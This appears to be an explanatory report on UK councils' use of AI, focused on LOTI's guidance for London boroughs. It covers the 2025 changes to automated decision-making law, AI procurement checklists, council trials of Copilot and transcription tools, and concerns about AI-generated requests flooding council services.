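Until February 2026, an organisation could leave a significant decision entirely to software only if a contract made it necessary, the law required or authorised it, or the person consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets organisations rely on almost any of the normal legal grounds, including a council's public tasks. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as a person's health, ethnicity or religion.

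In return, an organisation must tell people about the decision, let them put their case, arrange for a person to intervene if they ask, and allow them to contest the result. The regulator describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

*The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) regulations brought these rules into force on 5 February 2026. LOTI's introduction to the Shoosmiths report describes the changes as "upcoming", although LOTI's *Blog Archives* dates the introduction to 11 May 2026. A council officer who relied on it could have thought that the old restrictions still applied.

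The ICO has also not finished updating its guidance to reflect the law. The consultation on the draft ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the ICO expected to publish the final version that summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still called the guidance "forthcoming". According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version will stay available until the new one is final. That version predates the new rules and the draft may still change, so councils do not yet have final guidance on the new rules.

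A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the code will also draw on a call for evidence about agentic AI, meaning AI that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks.

### An invented example: refusing a council tax discount

Suppose a borough uses software to check claims for the council tax discount for people who live alone. The software compares each claim with other records, estimates how likely it is that a second adult lives there, and recommends refusing 600 claims. An officer approves each refusal in five seconds, finishing all 600 in 50 minutes, and the council sends the letters. If the officer spent four minutes on the evidence for each claim, the work would take 40 hours.

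These decisions are significant because they change how much tax people owe, and the software evaluates each household. The officer can change the recommendations and sees them in time to do so, but could hardly consider the evidence in five seconds. Under the ICO's draft, all 600 refusals would probably count as solely automated.

The officer's approval rate would not be enough to tell whether the officer was checking the recommendations properly. If 30 of the recommendations were wrong, a perfect reviewer would still approve 95% of them. An officer who approved everything would have a rate of 100%, which is not very different, but 30 households would wrongly lose their discount.

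Since February 2026, the lack of meaningful review has not in itself made such decisions unlawful. But the borough believes an officer is making them, so it has probably not set up the safeguards that residents are entitled to. It could give officers enough time and information to review the decisions properly, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. If the discount depended on a disability, the tighter limits on health data would apply and might rule out the second option.

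Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the new safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. By choosing proper review, the borough would therefore owe residents fewer of these safeguards. Huq argues that public authorities' existing common-law duty to inquire (to gather the information they need before deciding) should help to fill the gap.

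Other duties apply whoever makes the decision. Shoosmiths explains that residents can object when a council processes their data as a public task, and the council must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Councils must also consider the effect on equality, and cannot hand this duty to a supplier. In a 2020 case about police facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that a manufacturer's refusal to reveal technical details did not excuse the police from this duty.

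### What LOTI asks beyond the law

LOTI's *Humans in the Lead* explains that LOTI deliberately stopped saying "humans in the loop" because it wants people to keep significant control over automated processes. It holds that there must always be someone who can control the process, explain why particular things happened and respond directly to residents. Together with the 16 recommendations, this asks more of councils than the law does:

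| | What the law requires | What LOTI asks |
|---|---|---|
| Informing residents | A privacy notice, and an explanation of any significant decision that software makes alone | Details of data use in plain language, and direct notice of complex uses such as surveillance technology |
| Challenging decisions | The safeguards for solely automated decisions, and the right to object to public-task processing | A simple way to challenge any data-related decision |
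| Assessing projects | An impact assessment if the risk is high, and attention to equality | An ethics assessment that other boroughs can read, and advice from an ethics board |
| Human control | Meaningful review, or the safeguards if there is none | Someone who can control the process, explain it and answer to residents |

In the council tax example, LOTI's principle would apply whichever option the borough chose. Someone would have to be able to tell a resident why the software indicated that a second adult lived in their home. This could rule out some products, since a council cannot explain a result if neither its staff nor the supplier understands how the software produced it.

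But the principle does not require a person to approve every decision. A single manager who understood the software, could switch it off and answered residents' questions might satisfy it for all 600 refusals, although the ICO would still class those refusals as solely automated. LOTI has not said how many decisions one person can realistically oversee in this way. It leaves service managers, lawyers and information governance leads to plan monitoring and appeals together before a system goes live.

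## What has LOTI advised and tried on AI?

In September 2023, LOTI published its first detailed advice on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code in response to a request. At the time, most council use of it consisted of individual officers trying ChatGPT. LOTI has since turned to how councils buy AI and, in 2026, to whether AI could help them deal with residents' requests.

### The 2023 guidance

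LOTI's *Guidance on Generative AI* consists of a single sheet for council leaders, a guide for all staff, a longer guide for chief information officers, and a "state of play" report on what councils were doing. LOTI prepared them in summer 2023, using a public survey, interviews with officers and AI experts, two roundtables and desk research.

Only 37 people answered the survey. More than a third of them knew of no use of generative AI in their organisation, according to UKAuthority, a news site on public sector technology. They may have missed some use, since officers could easily use ChatGPT without telling anyone. In LOTI's *The State of Play of AI in Local Government* (2023), Sam Nutt wrote that the officers who used it mostly had jobs with a lot of research and writing. Some councils were also exploring AI for searching their own public documents, analysing call centre transcripts and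 drafting letters on non-sensitive matters.

LOTI told council leaders in its *Generative AI Guidance for Local Authority Leaders* that they could give staff general tools such as ChatGPT or apply a model to the council's own data. The second option would cost more at first but could achieve more. LOTI also asked leaders to train staff, prepare their data, write rules on AI and redesign services instead of only making them cheaper.

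The guide for technology chiefs advised them to start from the outcome they wanted and to review their choices often, because the technology was changing quickly. For high-risk uses, it suggested safe testing environments and synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones). Government Transformation's *LOTI publishes guidance for local councils on using GenAI* adds that LOTI wanted people to keep making the judgement calls that someone has to answer for.

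LOTI's *Generative AI Guidance for Council Officers* gives staff six rules:

- Consider yourself accountable for everything the AI creates.
- Follow the council's existing data policies.
- Never upload private information about residents.
- Check that the output suits the local social and political context.
- Say so when AI has played a significant part in something important or in a message to residents.
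- Do not let AI make your decisions.

In one worked example, a transport researcher uses ChatGPT to turn a think tank's report into a briefing. The researcher asks for a summary, notices that it doesn't explain why the idea is new, asks again, and then has ChatGPT copy the format of an earlier briefing. The researcher adds a footnote telling the director that ChatGPT helped. LOTI thought this might save an hour or two.

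### What has dated and what LOTI has added

The rules on accountability, privacy and disclosure have lasted better than the practical tips. The staff guide lists Bard, which Google has since renamed Gemini, and says Microsoft's Copilot will arrive "soon". LOTI promised an update on Copilot, but the published guide has none. The guide also advises officers to break a task into stages and correct the AI between them. AI agents can now carry out long tasks by themselves, so officers may need more help checking finished work than steering each step.

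LOTI's reason for its last rule is also out of date. It told staff that generative AI could not evaluate information to make decisions, which is no longer true of the best models. A better reason is that someone has to be accountable for each decision.

Councils' use of AI has spread. The MJ's *AI use increases but barriers remain* reports a Local Government Association (LGA) survey in which the share of councils using no AI fell from 19% to 11% in a year. That survey counted councils and covered all kinds of AI, so its figures are not directly comparable with LOTI's.

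By May 2026 LOTI's director, Eddie Copeland, was giving borough leaders different advice. "You cannot procure your way out of hard organisational change," he wrote in LOTI's *Putting in place the enabling conditions for AI*. Most AI tools have to work with a council's existing systems, many of which cannot easily exchange data. Long contracts tie councils to products that may be outdated within months. Copeland also warned of a "skills debt", in which staff who let AI write their notes and reports may be less able in three years to judge whether the drafts are good.

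He advised leaders to stop demanding a forecast of savings before each trial, since nobody can make an honest one for a new tool, and instead to run several small experiments and measure their combined return. For day-to-day use, LOTI added a template for designing AI projects in November 2025 and a shared library of prompts in July 2026. LOTI's *London Prompt & Productivity Library* explains that the library grew out of one in Croydon, which let staff copy and adapt tested prompts.

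### Faculty's part in the advice

LOTI wrote the 2023 guide for technology chiefs with Faculty, a company that makes AI software, and describes the firm's contribution as "expert input". It then commissioned Faculty to identify uses for AI in adult social care and housing, and published the two reports in July 2024. Faculty stands to gain if councils decide they need AI. Nutt wrote in LOTI's *How should councils approach using AI in adults social care* that LOTI wanted Faculty's service design and technical expertise. He also observed that councils have little in-house expertise compared with the companies selling to them, but did not discuss Faculty's interest.

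Council officers had a real say in the process. Faculty spoke to more than 18 people across six boroughs about the problems in their work and drew up about 20 ideas. Eleven borough staff scored the ideas for impact. Faculty's data scientists scored them for technical feasibility, so the company was judging whether the kind of product it sells would work. Because the research was meant to find uses for AI, the ideas could not have included hiring more staff or shortening a form.

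Each report shortlists seven ideas. Those for social care include transcribing meetings, sorting incoming requests by urgency and predicting who will need care. Those for housing include summarising repair requests, detecting damp and mould, and matching households to homes. LOTI's *AI Opportunities in Adult Social Care* says each idea comes with a page on its feasibility, impact and risks. Nutt cautioned that officers under financial pressure had favoured quick wins, leaving less room for ideas that might change a service more deeply.

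### The guide to buying AI

Councils usually buy AI from companies, so many of their chances to control it come before they sign a contract. LOTI worked for about a year on a guide with the LGA, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which regulates equality law. LOTI announced the guide on 16 April 2025 in *New guide to procurement, implementation and ongoing use of AI-based technologies*. Victoria Blyth, the information governance lead, was one of the main authors, and many of the questions came from the boroughs' governance officers.

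The LGA's *Responsibly buying AI* covers data protection law and the public sector equality duty, which requires councils to consider how their decisions affect discrimination, equality of opportunity and relations between different groups. The guide arranges its questions by job. In January 2026, LOTI's *Procurement checklists for building equality and data protection into your AI commissioning* rearranged the material by stage into six checklists.

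A hypothetical council wants a tool to record and transcribe social workers' interviews with residents and draft the case notes. Before inviting bids, the project team would speak to the council's data protection, equality, procurement and cyber security specialists. It would have to say what problem it wants to solve and whether something other than AI, such as a shorter form, would do. It would also start impact assessments on data protection and equality. Interviews contain details of people's health and family lives, often including relatives who are not in the room, so the team should ask whether residents would expect to be recorded and whether they can refuse. It should also decide how to measure success, for example by timing how long social workers spend on notes now.

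The invitation to bid would set out the standards suppliers must meet, the evidence they must provide, and when the council could review or end the contract. The council could ask for suppliers' own impact assessments and for test results broken down by group.

A transcription tool's average accuracy can hide poor results for some speakers. Suppose a bidder reports that its tool gets 96% of words right. It might get 97% right for nine-tenths of the people in the test and 87% for the remaining tenth, whose accents or speech impairments it handles badly. In a 5,000-word interview, that means 150 wrong words for someone in the first group and 650 for someone in the second. The council's equality officer should see those figures before it chooses a supplier. Its other specialists would check where the data goes and who built the model, since the bidder may be reselling another company's.

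The contract should specify what the supplier may do with the recordings. LOTI recommends against letting suppliers use council data to train AI for other customers. Some AI companies also automatically flag disturbing content and have an employee read it. An interview about child abuse could easily trigger this, so the guide suggests writing an exemption into the contract. The supplier should also have to give written notice before it changes or adds to the AI.

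Before social workers start using the tool, the council would train them to check its drafts, tell residents how it uses their data and what rights they have, and publish the contract with any confidential parts removed. It would then review the tool at the end of the pilot, every year, and whenever the product changes. If the supplier added a feature that recommended how much care a person should receive, the council would need to assess it as a new use, even if the feature arrived in a routine upgrade.

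The council can stop at any point before signing, and both documents describe this as a legitimate outcome. Both would prompt the council to ask for the 87% figure, but neither sets a threshold for judging whether 87% is good enough. The guide also predates the new rules on automated decisions and still refers to the legislation as a bill.

Boroughs also have plenty of other guidance. MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) reports on sessions the local government ministry held with 60 councils in April 2026. The councils found the guidance on responsible AI fragmented and too high-level, with no clear minimum that every council should meet. Their complaint was about guidance in general, and LOTI's checklists are more practical than most. The ministry is now paying the LGA to develop a national playbook and a standard assessment template.

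### What councils tried and measured

Ealing Council tested Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into Office software, with 250 staff for four months in 2024. It surveyed them, held sessions where they compared experiences, and interviewed 10% of them. In LOTI's *Learnings and Reflections from GenAI Trial at Ealing Council*, the council's Ada Maymó Costa reported that 86% of staff in the survey said they saved at least 30 minutes a day, and up to 25% said they saved more than 90 minutes.

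Thirty minutes a day would come to about 110 hours over a 220-day working year. But the time savings are staff members' own estimates, and Maymó Costa does not say how many people answered or describe a comparison group without Copilot. One manager said that a survey that might once have taken several days to produce now took less than 30 minutes. Those days would have included waiting for colleagues' comments, so the saving in work was probably much smaller. Staff also wanted more reliable results and better links with other software, including the council's Mosaic system. The trial gives good reason to think that many staff found Copilot useful, but it cannot establish how much time the council gained.

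In 2025 the government's AI team tested an early version of a transcription tool called Minute with more than 400 users in 22 councils across England. LOTI set up the online forum where the councils shared documents, and advised on the data processing agreement. The LGA's *Community led innovation in local government* reports that some users said they had halved the time they spent taking notes. Running the tool cost less than £3 per user per month, though this excludes the staff time councils spent approving it and training people.

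Three councils finished their internal approval checks in under two weeks, ten took two to four weeks, and nine took more than a month, for a trial meant to last six weeks. Many had started by writing impact assessments from scratch, the kind of duplication LOTI exists to prevent. Wokingham had tested the tool earlier, and sharing its completed assessments helped other councils move faster.

Other London pilots have produced less evidence so far. Croydon Council reports in *AI assistant trial to help residents find council tax information* that its assistant gave good answers to over 80% of questions in testing. *Camden's Generative AI Pilot Programme* describes six-month cycles with 100 to 200 participants, in which the council compares changes in productivity and quality with the cost of the tools. This should make it easier to decide which tools to keep.

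Most of LOTI's own figures on AI measure activity. Its AI network has over 200 officers, and a smaller group meets every month to discuss problems with adopting generative AI. In the year to June 2026, 600 people took its prompt-writing training, and LOTI reported that members had tried "dozens" of new uses. The prompt workshop it advertised for October 2026 was a one-hour online session. These figures show that officers want help, but they don't measure whether that help improves their work.

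In LOTI's *Baselining, the key to unlocking value in local government using AI*, published in June 2026, Sarbjit Bakhshi wrote that boroughs had introduced many technologies well but had not measured the resulting efficiencies. Bakhshi added that teams often justified a purchase afterwards with benefits nobody had been tracking, and recommended working out what a service costs before changing it.

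### Could residents' AI flood councils with requests?

One respondent to the 2023 survey predicted that AI would cause "an increase in work which can only be dealt with by AI". This concern is now known as "agentic flooding", a term Computer Weekly credits to Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in Berlin. Computer Weekly gives the example of an AI agent that researches, writes and submits an appeal against a council tax band for about 12p. Many people who once wouldn't have thought an appeal worth the trouble might then make one.

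Some evidence suggests that this is already happening. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* relays officers' reports that AI-written requests can be long, repetitive and hard to interpret, and says that AI "may explain" why many public authorities received more requests in 2025. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* describes a collection of cases, including a German court case with submissions of more than 4,000 pages. Sixty per cent of the cases involved a larger number of submissions, but a collection of flooding cases cannot show how common flooding is. LOTI went further than the ICO and wrote that residents' use of AI "is causing" more frequent and more complex requests.

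LOTI started a project on the problem on 17 April 2026 and planned to work with three to five boroughs for six to eight weeks. LOTI's *Agentic AI in Council Services* describes the work. At a workshop in May, service managers mapped how they handled requests for information, council tax enquiries, and first contacts and referrals in adult social care. LOTI then examined the options with Barking and Dagenham Council and techUK, the technology industry's trade association, which surveyed its members about products already on the market.

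They concluded that boroughs should put a single shared AI layer in front of their existing systems to prepare cases for them, rather than buy or build a separate tool for each service. For example, if a resident wrote to claim a council tax discount after moving house, the layer might ask for a missing date, summarise the claim, flag anything that looked risky and pass a structured file to the council tax team. The same components could also prepare an information request or a safeguarding referral.

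This is more modest than the project's stated aim of using AI agents to connect services and resolve residents' requests, and probably safer, because the existing teams would still handle the cases. But officers would have just as many cases to decide, and perhaps more if the layer made applying easier. Copeland had warned in May that adding AI to an existing process can simply move the bottleneck. A shared layer would also spread its mistakes across services, and leaving a detail out of a safeguarding summary could do far more harm than leaving one out of a council tax claim.

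The project, which LOTI lists as completed, was a study. LOTI did not build the layer or test it on residents' requests. It produced indicative timelines for the layer and five uses of it, based on assumptions about team size, and gave the details only to its members. LOTI's next steps are to promote the idea and share what boroughs learn, since it cannot require any borough to build the layer.

### What can residents find out?

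In July 2026, Worthy, Horvath and colleagues, from Birkbeck, University of London, and the civic technology charity mySociety, published a first attempt to map AI in London's 32 boroughs. They searched council documents, news reports, existing surveys and councils' logs of freedom of information requests. They could find only uses that had left some public trace, so the true number is probably higher.

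They found 12 uses of AI in adult social care, mostly for taking notes, and seven in housing. Another five were chatbots that answer residents' questions. The uses varied widely in scale. Hillingdon's chatbot handled 40% of the council's contact with residents.

The researchers called the ways of finding out about these systems a "patchwork". Several of the things they counted correspond to what LOTI has recommended since 2022:

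| What LOTI recommends | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Record AI systems on the national Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 4 boroughs had done so |
| Publish how the council uses data and AI | 11 boroughs had published a strategy or similar document |
| Set up an ethics board | 4 boroughs had an oversight board, and 3 were setting one up |
| Tell residents when AI is used, and consult them | Not counted |

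The transparency standard is voluntary for councils, and a strategy may reveal little about a particular system. Local media had covered AI in 16 boroughs, so residents were more likely to find a news story than a council strategy. Worthy and colleagues found the results troubling because London should be an easy test. Its boroughs have years of experience with algorithms, and local media and universities to scrutinise them.

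LOTI's record on openness is mixed. It publishes its guidance and checklists and lets other councils adapt them. But it has given the detailed agentic AI timelines only to members, so residents can't easily judge how much work the proposed layer would involve, even though their councils would pay for it.
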